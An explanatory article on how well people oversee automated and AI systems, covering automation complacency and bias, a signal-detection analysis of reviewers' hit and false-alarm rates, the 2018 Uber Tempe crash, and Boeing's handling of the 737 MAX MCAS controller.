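# How well people oversee automated and AI systems, and what operators should be told

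## What overseeing an automated system involves

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person who can question, override or stop it. Pilots oversee an autopilot, radiologists check software that reads scans, and programmers accept or refuse the commands that an AI coding agent generates. A person who supervises a system while it runs is its operator, but "overseer" is a better word when the job is mainly to review or approve. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By "deliberate" they mean that somebody has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and give them a place in the organisation.

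Governments have come to rely on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for high-risk systems to guard against dangers that engineers have not managed to remove. It is less clear whether people can do the job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself lead to better outcomes.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

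A person can oversee an automated system before, during or after it acts. In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve each action before it happens. For example, a hospital might use software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans, with a radiologist who confirms or rejects each mark before anyone acts on it. An autopilot acts continuously while the pilot watches and steps in if something looks wrong, so doing nothing counts as consent. Engineers often say the human is "in the loop" in the first arrangement and "on the loop" in the second. An organisation can also let the system run and review its decisions later, reversing those it still can and adjusting the system for next time.

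Inattention has different consequences in each arrangement. An inattentive approver holds up the work and may be tempted to clear the queue by agreeing to everything, while an inattentive pilot lets errors through. A later reviewer can't prevent harm already done, but has more time and can see patterns across hundreds of cases that no single output would show. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts intervening during operation, reversing a faulty decision later and adjusting the system's parameters as forms of oversight.

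Most organisations will need more than one kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy, and a governance committee can restrict its use to certain groups of patients. One person may hold several of these roles.

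### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why overseeing automation is difficult is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable, automates as much as possible, and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator no longer does the routine work, but has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

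Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator adjusts a process's output smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has been watching instead of controlling may perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience.

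The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time. Yet a take-over usually means that something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

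Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Managers can require a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge thought it a more serious difficulty that a person cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, since the owners installed it because it can decide faster and consider more dimensions than a person can. She called monitoring these decisions "an impossible task" because the person can only judge whether they look acceptable, and human judgement is a poor basis for that if it was inadequate for making the decisions in the first place.

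Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practice on simulators where that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she preferred teaching general strategies to drilling specific responses. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until the process is beyond control.

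Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and from plants she knew, and ran no new experiment. Her argument is strongest for sudden take-overs; she remarked that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But more time would not by itself remove the "impossible task". In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, illustrates the problem with doctors who are right in 80% of cases and must judge the diagnoses of an imaginary tool that is right in 90%. How often they could tell its good diagnoses from its bad ones depends on more than these averages. If the doctors have information about the patient that the tool lacks, they may be right in just the cases where it is wrong. If they work from the same data and find the same cases hard, they have little to add.

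### Attention and awareness

Bainbridge described a loss of performance that researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem. People whom automation has removed from active control are slower or worse at taking over when it fails. Part of what they lose is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. To act well, a plant operator who sees that the pressure in a tank is rising also needs to realise that a valve has stuck and foresee that the tank will reach its limit in four minutes.

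Automation complacency is checking a system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after it has performed well for a while. The definition includes the real error rate because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational to attend to other tasks when a system works reliably. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). For example, a doctor might prescribe the wrong drug because the software recommended it, or overlook a dangerous drug interaction because no warning appeared.

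Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also occurred in experts and in teams, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. That conclusion may be too broad, since Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors during training become better at spotting them later.

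Overseers can also trust a system too little. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) discusses both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human prediction even after an algorithm has proved more accurate. An overseer with this tendency will reject good outputs, and a fair measure of oversight has to count those mistakes too.

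### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues ask what must be true of a person before their oversight can reduce risk, and they arrive at four conditions.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. For a factory robot, that may mean a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, the right to disregard the ranking may be enough. If the stop button does not work, or the employer ignores every objection, the overseer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

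Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. This knowledge can be incomplete, as long as it is enough for the purpose.

Self-control is the capacity to decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion or the job itself can take it away. The job is at fault if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

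Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. The extreme failure is malice, as when a racist reviewer marks down applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can also do damage. For example, an employee who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

On this account, a person is an effective overseer if and only if all four conditions are met to a degree that suits the context. Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. So if a company puts someone in front of a screen without the time to understand it or the authority to act, that person can't fairly be blamed. EDPS similarly says that a human's presence should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

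The four conditions describe the overseer but don't specify how many errors that person will catch. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by its results, and describe three increasingly demanding standards. The lowest is that a human can take over safely when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next is that the human detects inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The highest is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. To know whether a team has reached synergy, one has to count mistakes of both kinds.

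### Counting catches and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, a general account of decisions on uncertain evidence. Correct outputs sometimes look suspicious and wrong ones sometimes look fine, so the overseer has to decide, knowingly or not, how much suspicion is enough to act on. The outcome depends on the overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and their response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence.

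Two directly observable rates describe an overseer's performance. The hit rate is the share of the system's errors that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. The hit rate alone doesn't show how well an overseer tells errors from correct outputs, because an overseer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%.

Take a system that errs in 10 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct outputs. The reviewer removes 6 errors. There are 990 correct outputs, however, and 5% of 990 is about 50. If each overturned output gives way to a wrong one, the process ends with about 54 errors where the system alone would have made 10. The same reviewer does much better with a worse system:

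| System's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 54 |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| 77 | 46 | 46 | 77 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |

The break-even point lies at an error rate of about 7.7%. Below it, this reviewer makes matters worse on a plain count of mistakes.

A plain count is often the wrong measure. Missing a brain haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. Let p be the system's error rate, H the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and r the harm of a missed error divided by the harm of a wrongly overturned output. Review is then worth having, leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, when

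p × H × r > (1 − p) × F.

If the system makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases, r has to exceed only about 1.6. It has to exceed about 8 if there are 10 errors, and 83 if there is one. So as a system improves, a reviewer of fixed ability is worth keeping only for increasingly serious errors.

The reviewer could also become more cautious about overturning outputs. In the standard version of the theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. For this reviewer d′ is about 1.9. If d′ stays there while the reviewer demands stronger evidence, so that false alarms fall from 5% to 0.5%, the hit rate drops to about 25%, and the reviewer removes about 2.5 errors and adds 5. A reviewer with the same d′ who was determined to catch 90% of the errors would overturn about 27%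 of the correct outputs, or about 266 cases. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so to reduce both, the reviewer has to get better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Real reviewers can do worse than this imaginary one. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with advice from an AI. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants' final answers were right about 81% of the time. At that error rate, the imaginary reviewer would have made a small improvement. When the experimenters made the AI worse, the participants did better than the AI but worse than unaided judgement. Whether that counts as success depends on the comparison used, and Schlicker and colleagues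 say anyone setting up oversight should choose that comparison in advance. The laboratory task left out other information a doctor would have about a patient, so the exact figures may not apply in a clinic.

The arithmetic is also based on a fixed hit rate. Laboratory experiments on monitoring have tested whether people check less as errors become rarer. If they do, the reviewer of a very good system will catch a smaller share of its errors.

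### Three questions

The formula gives the consequences of a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but how often people actually catch errors and raise false alarms has to be learned from experiments, trials and accident investigations.

Agent transparency is how much of its goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty a system shows its operator. Operator information design is deciding what the operator sees or hears, in what form and when. With language models, this information can include a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before or while it answers or acts. More information might raise an overseer's sensitivity, but it might also use up attention or make a wrong answer more convincing.

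An information asymmetry exists when one party has relevant information that another lacks. It allows manipulation, which is steering a person's judgement by exploiting what they do not know or cannot check. It also affects collusion, in which parties meant to check or compete with each other cooperate secretly or tacitly at a third party's expense. The human often has less information, but an AI system can also lack information, for example about what its operator wants.

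## How people monitor automation that rarely fails

The first experiments to measure automation complacency used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a tracking task and a fuel-management task to do by hand, while an automated routine monitored the rest of the aircraft for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Each person flew four half-hour sessions.

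After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed at a constant level were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation's performance kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, this difference disappeared, and people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. An air traffic control simulation in the late 1980s had also found no loss of alertness or detection when a computer helped people look for conflicts between aircraft.

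Parasuraman and colleagues varied how steady the automation was, so evidence on rarer failures comes from other work. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Arizona, and concluded that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) summarises a related meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. As automation took over more of the work, from gathering information up to carrying out the decision, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people had poorer situation awareness and did worse when they had to take back control. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

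People may catch a smaller share of errors when a system is more reliable, but fewer errors may still get through overall. For example, if a reviewer catches 60% of the errors of a system that makes 10 per 1,000 cases, 4 get through. If engineers cut the system's errors to 3 per 1,000, at most 3 can get through, even if the reviewer stops looking. But if they cut the errors only to 6 and the reviewer's hit rate drops to 20%, nearly 5 get through, which is more than before the improvement.

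### Missed events and wrong advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether people with an imperfect automated aid do worse than people with none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they gave an aid to half of 80 student volunteers using a basic flight simulator. The other half used only the flight instruments and responded far more reliably to the events that the aid handled badly.

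A study called *Automation* compared people's performance on the same events with and without an aid. On the events where the aid failed, people without it responded correctly to nearly all, and people with it to about two thirds. On the other events, the aided group did modestly better. An organisation that looked only at average performance might therefore conclude that the aid was helping and not notice that its staff had become worse at the rare cases where they were most needed. Because both groups faced the same events, the aid explains the aided group's additional misses better than a general tendency to be careless does.

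In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible explanation is that a recommendation on the screen gives trained people something to check, while nothing prompts them to check when a warning is missing. Two-person crews in the same experiment were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced and to follow its wrong directions.

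Professional pilots make these errors too, although they know the instruments and have more at stake than students. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials, on simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. Mosier and her colleagues found this pattern only when they went back through the data, so feeling accountable may not be what made these pilots careful. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

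The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. When they explained their decisions, they mentioned indications they would have expected from a real fault. An investigator who relies on an operator's account of what they checked may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

### Misplaced attention or sensible economy?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias mainly by attention. An operator with several tasks has to divide attention between them. Performance on the manual tasks suffers as soon as the operator stops attending to them, while the automated task usually goes well without attention. The operator therefore shifts attention to the manual tasks, and each period without a failure makes this seem justified. This explanation fits the 1993 finding that the problem disappeared when operators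 had no manual tasks.

The same mechanism can produce automation bias. An operator who gets a recommendation may never look at the raw data that contradict it, or may look at them without taking them in. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of similar attentional processes. Alberdi et al., who studied people using computerised alerts in health care, argue for a wider range of causes and say that several mechanisms can lead to the same missed case. They object that calling the problem "over-reliance" presumes a cause, and can lead an organisation to order more training when training does not address the actual cause.

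There is also a more basic objection, which Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pressed in 2000. If a system hardly ever fails, a sensible person should check it less and spend the time on something else. Let q be the probability that a look will find a failure, L the loss that catching it would prevent, and c the cost of the look in neglected work. Looking is worthwhile when

q × L > c.

If one look in 10,000 finds a failure, looking is worthwhile only when missing the failure would be more than 10,000 times as bad as spending the effort to look. Someone who follows this rule perfectly will still miss failures now and then, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

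To tell complacency from a sensible division of effort, an experimenter has to record how often people check the automation, not just what they miss, and compare that with how often the odds of failure and the stakes would justify checking. The experimenter can also raise the stakes while keeping the failure rate the same, since people who divide their effort sensibly should then check more often. In the driving-simulator study *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), drivers monitored the automation more closely when the risk was higher. This is evidence that they hadn't simply stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they checked often enough.

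Other results are harder to explain as a sensible use of attention. In the 1993 experiment, some of the people whose automation had constant reliability were given a consistently poor routine, so they had every reason to watch it closely. Yet the constant-reliability group as a whole did worse than the group whose automation varied. This could still be rational if the varying routine gave people clearer evidence that it might fail, and so more reason to watch it. The pilots' false memories are harder to explain this way, because someone who deliberately skips a check to save time should know that they skipped it.

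The rational account seems right that reduced checking is not in itself a fault, but it does not specify whose interests should count. An operator who stops watching saves their own effort, while a missed failure may harm a patient, a passenger or a stranger in the road.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving system in a Volvo XC90, with one operator in the driver's seat. The operator's job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

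A camera inside the car recorded her gaze. During the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and the video:

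| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classification changes to "bicycle", with a predicted path in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
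| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for people who did that.

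Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system suppressed braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the strongest braking the engineers allowed could not prevent a crash, the system would not use it just to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator in these situations but gave her no signal when the delay began. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement along it.

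About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. If she had taken as long to respond to an alert issued when radar first detected the pedestrian, she would have had little margin, because the car needed another 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. An operator already watching the road would have been better placed. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

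Uber had removed several safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Volvo's automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

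Supervisors had video of every operator but rarely watched it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, checks of the recordings identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. These checks usually followed a report of a problem, and nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

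The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is only partly convincing. The participants in the 1993 experiment had other assigned tasks, and their monitoring worsened over about 20 minutes, whereas she was streaming a show from the start of the drive. If the system's good performance had made her complacent, it probably did so over months. She had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

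The NTSB also wrote that research consistently finds humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The single-task results from 1993 do not support so broad a claim, but they came from short laboratory sessions, whereas an Uber operator could drive for up to ten hours a day. Careful monitoring is tiring even when it involves no manual work. Drivers who monitored a simulated partially automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards as time went on, and reported high workload and stress.

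### Watching the road and still crashing

Volvo's test-track experiments show why it may not be enough to make sure that operators look at the road, an obvious response to Tempe. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised highly reliable automation that steered and kept its distance from the car in front. After 30 minutes, the lead car moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The driver had to react because the automation did not.

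The experimenters had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the object and did not realize in time that they had to act.

This result is difficult for both sides of the argument about attention. The drivers who crashed had not saved any effort by looking elsewhere, so neither a rational choice to save effort nor where they were looking explains much.

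*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) reanalysed the full drives of 54 of these participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were linked to crashing. A monitoring system might therefore identify some at-risk drivers before a conflict occurs, although the researchers developed their prediction method on people who all faced the same staged event.

In related experiments, a more automated version of the car asked drivers to take over before the same obstacle appeared, and none crashed. The request made it clear who had to act. But such a request can help only if the software detects in time that a human must take over, and Uber's software recognised an emergency just 1.2 seconds before impact.

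### What helps people stay alert

Varying the automation's reliability improved monitoring in the 1993 experiment, but an airline can't deliberately make its autopilot less reliable for ten minutes in every twenty. People may be slow to learn from changes in reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants used an aid that became either more or less reliable over time, and received immediate feedback on their results. Their trust declined in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

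An organisation can achieve something similar more safely by planting harmless, simulated errors in the operator's work and checking whether the operator catches them. Errors met in training can help people spot later ones, but a single failure may not keep an operator alert for long. *How Can I Trust You?* tested the hypothesis that drivers would monitor more when the automation temporarily failed, then relax slowly once it worked again. Monitoring rose during the failure but fell back as soon as it ended, and trust recovered too. The study used failures in a driving simulator, not a programme of planted errors, but its results suggest that occasional tests would do little to keep operators alert between them.

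Planted failures also let an organisation measure the hit rate, whether or not they keep operators alert. If a system makes one real error per 1,000 cases, a supervisor would need about 50,000 cases to see how an operator handles 50 errors. If the supervisor plants 50 errors and the operator catches 30, the estimated hit rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. This estimate may be too high, because operators may learn to recognise the planted errors or find them easier to catch than real ones. Planting errors often could also make operators more suspicious in general, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

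Bainbridge proposed that operators regularly take control by hand, and Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that this can improve monitoring. They used the same kind of cockpit simulation as the 1993 study and gave the automated task back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation resumed, those participants detected more of its failures than people whose task had stayed automated throughout. Unlike planted failures, manual control also exercises the skills needed to take over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes how automatic steering breaks the link between where drivers look and how they move the wheel. In an earlier experiment that it discusses, drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers, but drove less steadily once they took over. Manual practice is harder to arrange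 where the machine works faster than a person can, or where handing over control is dangerous.

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB welcomed these changes as a beginning. The camera would very likely have flagged an operator watching television, but it would not have flagged the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle. The benefit of a second person is also less certain, because two-person crews in the laboratory missed as much as people working alone. But those crews shared the same imperfect aid, and none of them had to notice that a colleague was watching a phone.

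## The Boeing 737 MAX controller its pilots were not told about

Boeing did not tell most 737 MAX pilots about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), one of the aircraft's control functions, until after the first of two crashes to which it contributed. The crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional automation rather than AI, since it followed fixed rules and did not learn. The case is relevant here because it is an extreme example of withholding information from operators, and because the second crash happened after Boeing had disclosed the system.

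Much of what the public knows about Boeing's decisions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it draws heavily on Boeing's emails and records, so its account of events is harder to dispute than its judgments.

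### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but US rules require a smooth response. To correct this, MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail.

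MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down needlessly. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. About five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS would act again if the reading was still high.

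As Boeing's engineers first designed it, MCAS activated only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees each time. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Two activations could now move it 5 degrees, whereas the original version would have needed more than eight. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis for the stronger version.

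On Lion Air flight 610, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. MCAS activated once the pilots retracted the wing flaps. The nose dropped and the column became heavy. Pulling the column moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser, but the stabiliser can overpower it. Investigators found in a simulator that the column was too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

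### Why Boeing left it out of the manual

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee that training material should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, and no more detail than is useful to them. This principle is reasonable, because every page about a background function takes attention from the others. Boeing also expected MCAS to act only far outside normal flight.

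Boeing also thought an existing procedure covered a failure of the controller. Pilots learn to deal with a "runaway stabiliser", in which the electric motor drives the stabiliser towards one end of its range. They can stop the motor with two cutout switches that disconnect its power. A procedure based on what pilots can observe lets them act without first working out which component has failed.

But Boeing also had commercial reasons. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines, which had placed 200 firm orders, required it to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required that training. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system, because emphasising that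 it was new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

The description was technically accurate. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and it described the function to Southwest in a 2014 presentation. But Southwest's pilots say they learned of it only after the Lion Air crash.

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the programme's leaders approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that they would not notice it. Researchers use "agent transparency" to mean nearly the opposite. His argument fitted the old MCAS much better than the new one. The FAA official who agreed to the deletion did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical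 pilot did.

### Four seconds or ten

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within four seconds, and Boeing applied that assumption to MCAS. The House committee cites a review in which several countries' aviation authorities found no studies supporting the guidance.

Boeing had evidence against it. In simulator tests in 2012, one test pilot responded to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic". Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews would be too slow, but one failure in two attempts was a good reason to run more tests. Boeing's tests also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would cause, which may well have made the task too easy.

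The engineer who reported these results asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic. In six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second result but kept the lower rating, "hazardous", because it assumed that pilots would be trained and would work as a team. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the result.

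Because Boeing expected the pilots to intervene, it did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The pilots were therefore the backup for a single sensor, and most did not know the function it controlled existed.

In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS malfunction. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing decided at a review meeting that no further redesign was necessary, and later said its experts had expected crews to cope by using familiar techniques. The chief project engineer told the committee that he had approved the redesign of MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly,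 or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to it.

### The missing alert

The MAX was supposed to have a standard alert, AOA Disagree, that appeared when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Over 80% of the aircraft had no working alert. In 2015, a supplier corrected a different fault in the display software and unintentionally made the alert depend on an optional angle-of-attack dial, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing tested and accepted the new software without noticing the mistake.

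Boeing discovered the problem with the alert in August 2017 and postponed the repair until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. This was arguably worse than saying nothing, since a pilot who trusted the manual would take the absence of an alert as evidence that the sensors agreed. In laboratory experiments, people often missed problems that an automated aid did not flag.

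Boeing argued that the missing alert did not reduce safety. The FAA agreed that its safety rules did not require the alert, but said the alert had to work once it was part of the approved design. The alert could have led Lion Air's crew or mechanics to the faulty sensor a day before the crash, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

### Three flights with the same failure

MCAS acted on false readings on three flights, and pilots on the first of them landed safely.

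| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about MCAS | None | None | Boeing had sent a notice to airlines |
| Cutout switches | Used, on a third pilot's advice | Not used | Used, but power apparently restored later |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed after 13 minutes; 189 dead | Crashed after 6 minutes; 157 dead |

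On 28 October, the aircraft flew with a refurbished, wrongly calibrated sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. So the existing procedure could work even for people who had never heard of MCAS, as Boeing had assumed, although the pilot who thought of it was not flying the aircraft.

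After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not the stabiliser's movement or the use of the switches. If he had known about MCAS, he might have realised that these were the most important details. The next day's crew therefore took off with the same sensor and without knowing what had saved the previous flight.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of flight 610. Inexperience is not an obvious explanation, because the captain had over 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer over 4,200. Indonesian investigators noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the Speed Trim system, which also moves the stabiliser, but more slowly. Their final report blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported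 that they also criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

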